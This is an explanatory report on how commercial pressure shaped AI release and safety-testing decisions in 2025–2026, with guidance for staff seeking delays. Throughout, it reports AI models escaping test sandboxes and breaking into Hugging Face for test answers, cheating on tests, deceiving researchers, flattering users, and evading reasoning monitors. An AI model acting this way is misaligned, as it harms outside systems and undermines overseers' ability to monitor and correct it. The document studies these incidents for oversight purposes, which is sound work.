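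3. Find which measurements decided the launch. A company collects many results, but only some of them can stop a release. If user ratings outweighed a warning from testers, commercial goals may have shaped the release even though the date never moved.
4. Look for a rival's launch shortly before the release, and for a change of plan after it. The change of plan is much better evidence, because launches are frequent. If rivals together launched two notable models a month at random times, the chance of at least one in the three weeks before any given release would be about 75%.
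5. Test other explanations. Automated tests may do in a day what people once did in weeks, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. Governments affect timing as well: according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a limited preview because the US government asked for one. For each explanation, work out what else would have to be true, and check that.

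### OpenAI's testing windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. Testers had less than a week with o3, a more capable model released on 16 April 2025. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names as Meta, Google and xAI.

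On these figures, testers had less than an eighth of the time they had once needed to find serious problems. But the figures compare only one early model with one later model. Other reports provide some of the missing data, including METR's own and miclchen's list of testing windows in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Release | Who tested it | Reported time |
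|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | One week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release |
| o3 | April 2025 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | Under a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
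| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

The large drop in testing windows had already happened by May 2024, so the short window for o3 continued a practice that was about a year old. The windows did not shrink steadily afterwards, since METR had GPT-5 for four times as long as it had GPT-4.5. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the testers did different work and some received an unfinished version.

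GPT-4 is a fair baseline for testing under little commercial pressure, because its six months of testing began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when OpenAI had no mass-market product to defend. But the comparison is imperfect. GPT-4 was less familiar to its testers than later models were to theirs, which would justify longer testing whatever rivals were doing.

Comparing a release with another company's does not establish the cause either. According to Miclchen's list, METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and the UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. So at least two companies had short testing windows. Competition would produce this pattern, but so would both companies adopting better testing tools.

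OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Automation could explain why the same tests took less time, but not why OpenAI left some tests out. OpenAI had earlier committed to fine-tuning tests, in which testers train a model further on specialised material to see how dangerous someone determined to misuse it could make it. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run these only on older and less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its practices openly. The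 missing tests are the best evidence that efficiency does not fully explain the shorter testing, though OpenAI may have decided they weren't worth running for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

METR said publicly that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. It expected that more effort would bring out higher performance, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on companies for access. Complaining on the record could put that access at risk, so this statement deserves more weight than an anonymous one.

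When a reporter for the publication Obsolete asked about the shorter testing times, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's safety framework, which OpenAI had just updated. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Regardless of their content, published rules are weak evidence of how much time anyone had to apply them.

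The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a clearer case, because people inside the company described when managers had set the date. The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites three sources and reports that the tests took one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said in the Sun Journal's version of the Post article. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged the launch was stressful.

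The invitation shows that managers expected the tests to finish on time and come out well. It does not prove that a bad result would have made no difference, because the company could still have cancelled the party. Automation cannot explain this case, because the safety team was running a new procedure and said it needed more time.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users extravagantly and agreed with almost anything, which researchers call sycophancy. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it within about a week. They show that the measurements used to decide on the release mattered far more than its date.

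The problem began in training. OpenAI improves a finished model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes together probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

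Managers then had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

- Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results with the old one, users seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said that it felt slightly off.

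OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but those dealt mostly with malicious users. It tracked hallucination and deception but did not normally block a release over them. Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. They launched it because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". OpenAI later said that launching it was "the wrong call".

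The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. From that description alone, the episode could look like a technical mistake in training. Only in its longer account on 2 May did OpenAI disclose that testers had doubts and that it launched despite them, which is the part that bears on commercial pressure.

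*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later added the commercial background, drawing on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

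Nobody disputes that OpenAI gave user ratings more weight than the warning, but the two sides differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

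Employees had also warned earlier that overusing such ratings could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal extract quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept relying on the ratings because GPT-4o was so popular.

These accounts do not link the update to any rival's launch, so checking only for a nearby launch would have missed this case. Managers may have innocently trusted measured results over impressions, as many careful organisations would. But how often people come back is a measure of growth, and OpenAI required no test that could have counted against that measure. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

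OpenAI then promised that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or personality issues, could block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

The pressure continued. The version that OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, released in August, was less sycophantic, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goal in an attached memo was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

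### The "code red" and Google's Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the model topped public leaderboards. On 1 December OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

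Evidence that OpenAI changed its plan is more useful than the dates alone, which fit a hurried response but also many other explanations. The Verge reported on 5 December that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later that month and had brought it forward because of competitors. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* and TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* both give the new target as 9 December. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch in December, the release on 11 December came at most 20 days early.

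OpenAI denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct response to Gemini. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, as saying that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had been building the model for many months. Executives said selected business customers had been testing it for several weeks, which would mean a working version existed before the memo.

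That is good evidence that Google's launch did not cause OpenAI to build GPT-5.2, but it is weak evidence about the release date, because a company can spend months on a model and still launch it two weeks early. On the date, the reader has to choose between The Verge's unnamed sources and Simo's denial. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* slightly supports The Verge's account, since it mentions that some employees reportedly asked for a later release. They wanted more time to improve the model, though, which may not have included testing its dangers. Competition most likely moved the date by days or weeks, but it would take separate evidence to show that safety testing suffered.

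The "code red" is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. OpenAI's chief research officer said the company had declared several before to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt less than he feared, as Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports. His earlier fear could still have affected the release, because managers in early December could act only on what they believed then. But a belief that OpenAI was behind doesn't show that it became careless, since the laboratory evidence that falling behind makes competitors careless is weak.

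The most worrying part of the memo concerned measurements. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and a place at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. In April OpenAI had blamed signals of this kind for the sycophantic update. The memo therefore gave more weight to a kind of measure that had already misled the company once, which researchers would have missed if they had studied only release dates.

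### Outside testing in July 2026

By July 2026, testers in general were complaining about the shortage of time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they now had days to study a model before release, where they had once had weeks. Many also had to share a single connection with a usage limit with other testers. A tester who reaches the limit on the first morning of a week-long window gets much less than a week of testing, so the number of days can overstate how much testing was done.

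Testing costs were rising at the same time. Larger tests use more computing power, and older ones had become too easy for the best models. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

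Only some of this strain comes from commercial hurry. Costs are rising largely because models are becoming more capable, and would be a problem even for a company with no rivals. Companies choose to impose short testing windows and usage limits, although computing power is scarce. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that these problems arise because companies don't have to give testers access, so "you have to stay on their good side".

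Extra days of testing would not solve every problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any public model before it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

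Some harm also happens before the period a release timeline covers. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, happened during testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-ins, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. The timeline for any release after 2025 should therefore start when staff first used the model.

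Outside evaluators' access was improving in some places. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company in June. METR (2026) welcomed this but warned that checks before release cannot show whether a model is learning to evade monitoring. By late September, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators.

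Time and access matter only if companies act on what testers find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so the share without a response is probably lower. Investigators should still check what changed after the tests, as well as how long the tests lasted.

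### When customers pay for care

Commercial pressure can also lengthen testing or make a product safer. OpenAI says the legal software company Harvey, the retail platform Shopify, Zoom and other businesses tried GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release. A law firm that relies on cases invented by AI can lose clients, so its supplier has a reason to find such errors first. Altman asked for better reliability as well as speed and personalisation in his code red memo, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*.

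Users also helped to end the sycophantic update. Their complaints reached OpenAI within hours, and the company began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. But users had earlier rewarded the flattery, when the only evidence was which answers they preferred. Customers can push a company towards danger or away from it, depending on whether they can see the fault.

Business customers will look for wrong answers, broken software and leaked data, because those cost them money. They have little reason to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Several weeks of customer trials are therefore evidence that a company took care over reliability, but a poor substitute for the tests that the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI had cut. Companies have also held back releases in 2026, citing safety, so it would be wrong to attribute every release decision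 to commercial pressure.

### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Anonymous sources are good evidence of what they saw themselves. A tester knows how many days the company allowed and whether a planned test took place, but usually knows much less about why an executive chose the date. People who are unhappy with a decision are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Eight sources carry more weight than one if some work inside the company and others outside it, as the Financial Times' sources did. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), The Decoder and TechBriefly all repeated the same original report, so together they count as one report.

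Company statements deserve different weight depending on whom they help. OpenAI had nothing to gain from disclosing that it had overruled its testers, so that admission is stronger evidence than any outsider's account of the same meeting. A denial of motive, such as Simo's, is weak evidence because a company would issue it whether or not it had hurried. But a denial can include checkable facts that are very useful. For example, if the customers OpenAI named confirmed when they first received GPT-5.2, that would settle whether the model was ready before the code red.

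Dates alone can rule out a rival's launch as the cause of a decision if managers made the decision before the launch. They can also justify further questions, but they cannot show that pressure shortened a test, because the test may have been short due to a minor update or a faster method.

General opinion about the industry cannot replace evidence about the release itself. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave competition between developers the joint highest average severity of 24 AI risks, at 3.49 out of 5. That is a reason to take seriously the possibility that competition changed a release when there is little evidence, but it applies equally to every release, so it cannot show which ones competition changed.

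Three internal documents would settle most cases: the launch plan from before a rival's announcement, the list of planned tests showing which ones testers completed, and the note recording why managers approved the release. Outsiders rarely see any of them. When staff include dates and reasons in these documents, people can check the decision later, and it is harder for a manager to drop a test without saying so.

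## How to delay a release from inside a company

Staff who want to delay a release first have to decide which stage to delay, because a company trains, uses and sells a model in stages, and stopping one usually doesn't stop the others. They can then use the launch plan and the list of planned tests to prevent a rushed release, if managers agree before testing which results would delay it.

### What a company can delay

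| What stops | Example from 2026 | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anthropic moved the start of its next model from November to January | Sales and internal use of finished models, and later training of models past this stage |
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI stopped for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September | ChatGPT and sales to software developers |
| Internal use | Anthropic limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring | Testing, and use of older models |
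| Partner access | Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Training and most internal use |
| General release | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal use, partner access and work on the next model |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the company adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage produces much of a model's ability to act on its own and many of its unwanted behaviors.

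Delaying pre-training interrupts less of a company's work than other kinds of delay. It gives staff time to prepare before the company commits its hardware to the most expensive training run, though it doesn't make existing models safer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from Amodei's essay in which he says Anthropic wanted part of that time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy.

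Delaying general release protects customers from a flawed model, but staff can still use it to build its successor. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents happened during internal testing, so a later general release would not have prevented them. Limiting internal use addresses that danger but slows the company's own work. Anthropic has delayed both general release and internal use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that block harmful requests, were not good enough. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

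News reports often don't distinguish between these stages. Johnson described the November decision as a delayed release, although Anthropic had not begun pre-training the model. It helps to find out which stage stopped when a company is said to have "paused".

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version of it. The company held back the full version over concerns about "malicious applications", according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* in the newsletter mtslive. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after looking for misuse at each size and finding no strong evidence of it. By then two young researchers outside the company had published their own copy of similar size, so for the last few months the delay withheld little from anyone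 determined to have such a model. OpenAI could not undo any of the steps, because people could download and keep the files.

OpenAI held back GPT-4 for seven months, according to mtslive. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Most of the delays companies announced in 2026 lasted weeks, although the models were far more capable.

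Claude Mythos is the main exception. When Anthropic disclosed the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners. Partners connect to a Mythos model over the internet, so Anthropic can cut off their access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. The model also runs without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, because people who defend software need to find flaws and test whether an attack would work. Ordinary customers get models such as Claude Fable 5, which have safeguards. Partners therefore get a different product as well as earlier access.

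Partner access moves part of the danger onto other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. An outside testing environment should have been sealed, but someone had left it connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

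Anthropic then asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, state in every prompt what the model may interact with, and monitor each run so that they can end it. It also asked them to have the model try to escape from the environment, under close supervision, before a test begins. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing the matching rules for its Mythos partners, almost five months after the first of them had received a Mythos model. A company planning a staged release should have those rules ready before the first partner gets access.

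### The delays of July to November 2026

The sequence began in May, when OpenAI's agents started trying to leave a closed cybersecurity test, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*. OpenAI was slow to notice. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and that they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July.

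OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 7 August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached a critical level of cybersecurity skill, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

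By 1 September further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra did qualify. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company would release it anyway. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also gave both models very hard tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

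OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received it first and that paying users and developers would follow within days. How much of the 27 days was delay depends on the release date OpenAI had planned before August.

One safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no general rise in rule-breaking, so this was more a warning about future models than proof that Astra was dangerous. Still, several weeks of extra work had improved the model's behaviour without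 preserving one of the main ways of checking it.

The next escape came on 20 September. A model that was supposed to search for information during training got around its internet block through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach had not been enough. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reported that ChatGPT continued as normal and that OpenAI would abandon the affected run and start a new one. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

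During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers, and adds that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

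Reports differ on whether this was a delay. Beaumont calls it one, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, and Gangwar calls it cancelled. Either way, it is the clearest case of 2026 in which a company stopped a product close to launch because of internal tests. OpenAI also gave up less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so the company already had a strong new model to sell, and the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety.

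In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because the company had stopped only some kinds of training and had kept developing the models.

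On 30 November, Amodei announced the pre-training delay. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. The transfers may matter more than the delay, because 100 people do 100 person-years of work if they stay for a year, compared with about 12 if they stay for six weeks.

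### Step 1: agree the safety bar before anyone knows the results

Staff have to choose what triggers a delay. The company can wait for proof that a model is dangerous, or act when it can't rule the danger out. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra, so it tightened its controls 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. But this approach means some delays will turn out to have been unnecessary.

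They also have to choose between setting an absolute bar and requiring improvement on an earlier model. Most of the evidence OpenAI published for Astra compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in those tests, a big improvement on Sol's 59%, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. A bar that only requires improvement will pass a bad model if the previous one was worse. An absolute bar is better for the most harmful behaviour, while comparisons are adequate for faults that a company can correct after release.

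The usual mistake is to leave the standard for release vague until the results arrive, when everyone can see which interpretation would allow the launch. Staff can prevent this by writing down, before training ends, which tests they will use, how many times they will run them, and what result counts as a failure. The number of runs matters even if the model never misbehaves in them. If it makes no escape attempt in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

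A release standard can also be modelled too closely on the last accident. Astra was tested for cheating on tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, and it passed. Seventeen days after Astra's release, an OpenAI model in training escaped by a different route.

### Step 2: name who can say no

The power to stop a release can belong to the chief executive, a committee, the board or the head of safety. A committee that includes product managers will understand what a delay would cost the company, but its members may have promised customers a release date. A head of safety can decide faster but is easier to overrule or replace. People also leave, as OpenAI's previous head of safety systems did in 2026, so it's safer to give the power to a position, with a named deputy, than to one trusted person.

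A default in favour of stopping helps more than any choice of who decides. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes such a default. If the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, and they don't have to persuade a manager first.

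Often, though, the power to stop doesn't work in practice. On 20 September OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and 北京商报 reports that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm. Under the August rule it should have stopped after little more than half an hour. A company can find this kind of fault by raising a false alarm on a real training run, without warning the people on duty, and timing how long the run takes to stop.

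People can also misuse the power to approve things. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer. The company is tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning. Requiring a second signature and a written reason would also help, because both leave a record.

### Step 3: reserve the testing time

A company can reserve a number of days or an amount of testing before a release. It is better to specify both, because usage limits can prevent testers from working on some of those days, and to start counting the days when testers receive the version that customers will get.

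Safety work needs its own reserved computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If nobody has budgeted for that, safety staff will have to ask a product team to give up capacity shortly before a launch.

Testing is most often cut short because training finishes late and the launch date doesn't move. If a plan allows 21 days for testing but training runs 10 days late, testers get 11. Managers can avoid this by scheduling the launch for three weeks after the final version is ready, and by not announcing a calendar date until testing has started.

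Some testing can happen earlier, when faults are easier to fix. In February 2026, while training an early version of Mythos, Anthropic noticed that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model appeared to have learned to please whoever was scoring it. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from an earlier copy. If it had found the problem at the end, it might have had to repeat far more of the run.

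By spring the company was creating training tasks faster than staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It returned those tasks to use only after fixing them. This was one of the more useful delays of the year, and it did not depend on a launch date.

### Step 4: report evidence that executives can act on

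An executive deciding whether to delay a release needs to know the test result, the agreed limit, the likely harm and the available choices. A useful report might read (the figures here are invented): "In nine of 200 trials, the model used a password without permission. The agreed limit is two. Retraining should take three weeks. Until then, we could release the model without the ability to operate other software."

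The last sentence matters because it gives the executive an option between a full launch and no launch. OpenAI took such an option with Astra when it limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and gave others the rest of the model. Staff have to decide how many of these options to offer. A partial release is easier for managers to accept than a full delay, but offering one also makes it easier for them to avoid a full delay when the evidence supports it.

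Warnings usually fail because they are vaguer than the commercial evidence for releasing, as they were before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. When a tester has only an impression that a model is behaving badly, the best response is to ask for a day or two to write 50 prompts that should provoke the behaviour and record how often it appears.

Readers can also miss a bad result when it is surrounded by good news. OpenAI's published overview of Astra's safety lists the loss of monitorability fifth of seven points, and the other six are mostly about improvements and new protections. That order may suit a public document, but an internal report should start with anything that missed its threshold or got worse.

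### Step 5: state what would end the delay

A company can delay a release until a set date, until the system achieves a required result, or until whichever comes later. A date is easy to plan around, but it may arrive before anything has been fixed. Requiring a result keeps attention on the problem, but if the result proves unreachable, the delay has no end, and managers will be tempted to weaken the requirement. The most workable arrangement is to require a result and set a date for reviewing progress.

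Anthropic followed this pattern in the spring when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and it paused most new product features. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. The November delay is due for review in January, but the only public condition is that the company be satisfied with its progress.

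OpenAI's September condition for resuming was similarly open-ended. Beaumont quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed within days, after moving training to environments without internet access. That was a concrete change, but an outsider could not have known beforehand whether it would be enough.

A request to delay a release is stronger if it lists the work for each week and the people who will do it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies were not using the extra time to add serious preventative controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thought the first calls for a pause in 2023 made little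 sense because nobody could explain what to do with the time.

### How written rules bend

Staff who want a delay are in a better position if the company has already promised one in its safety framework. But the company can change its framework, and competition has given it reasons to.

The version OpenAI published in April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

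A reasonable argument for such a clause is that withholding a model protects fewer people if criminals can already get a similar dangerous ability from another company. But a second model can still add to the danger by being cheaper, easier to use or better at the task. The clause also lets the least careful company influence the standard everyone else applies, and OpenAI would be judging whether the conditions were met just when it had the most to gain from deciding that they were. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the strength of its own safeguards, not by this argument.

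In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a pledge not to train a model unless the company could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes the company's argument that if careful developers stopped alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One company could not promise protection against theft by a hostile state, for example, because the research organisation RAND had judged it currently impossible.

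Under the old pledge, staff could point to a rule, but now they have to persuade the company's leaders. Persuasion can work. Anthropic delayed pre-training in November because its leaders had decided to require a higher standard than the company then met. However, leaders with that power could also decide to lower the standard.

OpenAI began its latest revision of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, when it announced that the framework would need to cover training as well as release. According to Axios, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical. OpenAI had good reason to update it, because the Hugging Face breach happened at a stage where monitoring had been patchy. The August additions were stricter than what they replaced, but the timing was awkward, because OpenAI was rewriting its rules while Astra, which might cross their highest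 threshold, was waiting for release. OpenAI ultimately assessed Astra under the existing critical threshold.

Staff can reduce this conflict by asking that any looser rule apply only to models whose training starts after the change. They can also test a proposed revision on the company's last few models. If a model fails under the old rule but passes under the new one, managers should have to explain why.

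### What six weeks costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects a new model to bring in an extra $500 million a week. Before testing starts, it has to choose between one week of tests and seven. Testers think that there is a 10% chance the model has a serious fault, and that each week of testing has a 15% chance of finding the fault if earlier weeks have not. If the fault reached customers, it would cost the company $60 billion in lost business, repairs and lawsuits.

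One week of testing would find an existing fault 15% of the time, and seven weeks would find it 68% of the time (1 − 0.85⁷). The extra six weeks add 53 percentage points, and the fault exists in one case in ten, so the chance that the delay catches it is 5.3%. That chance is worth about $3.2 billion to the company (5.3% of $60 billion), slightly more than the $3 billion in sales it would give up.

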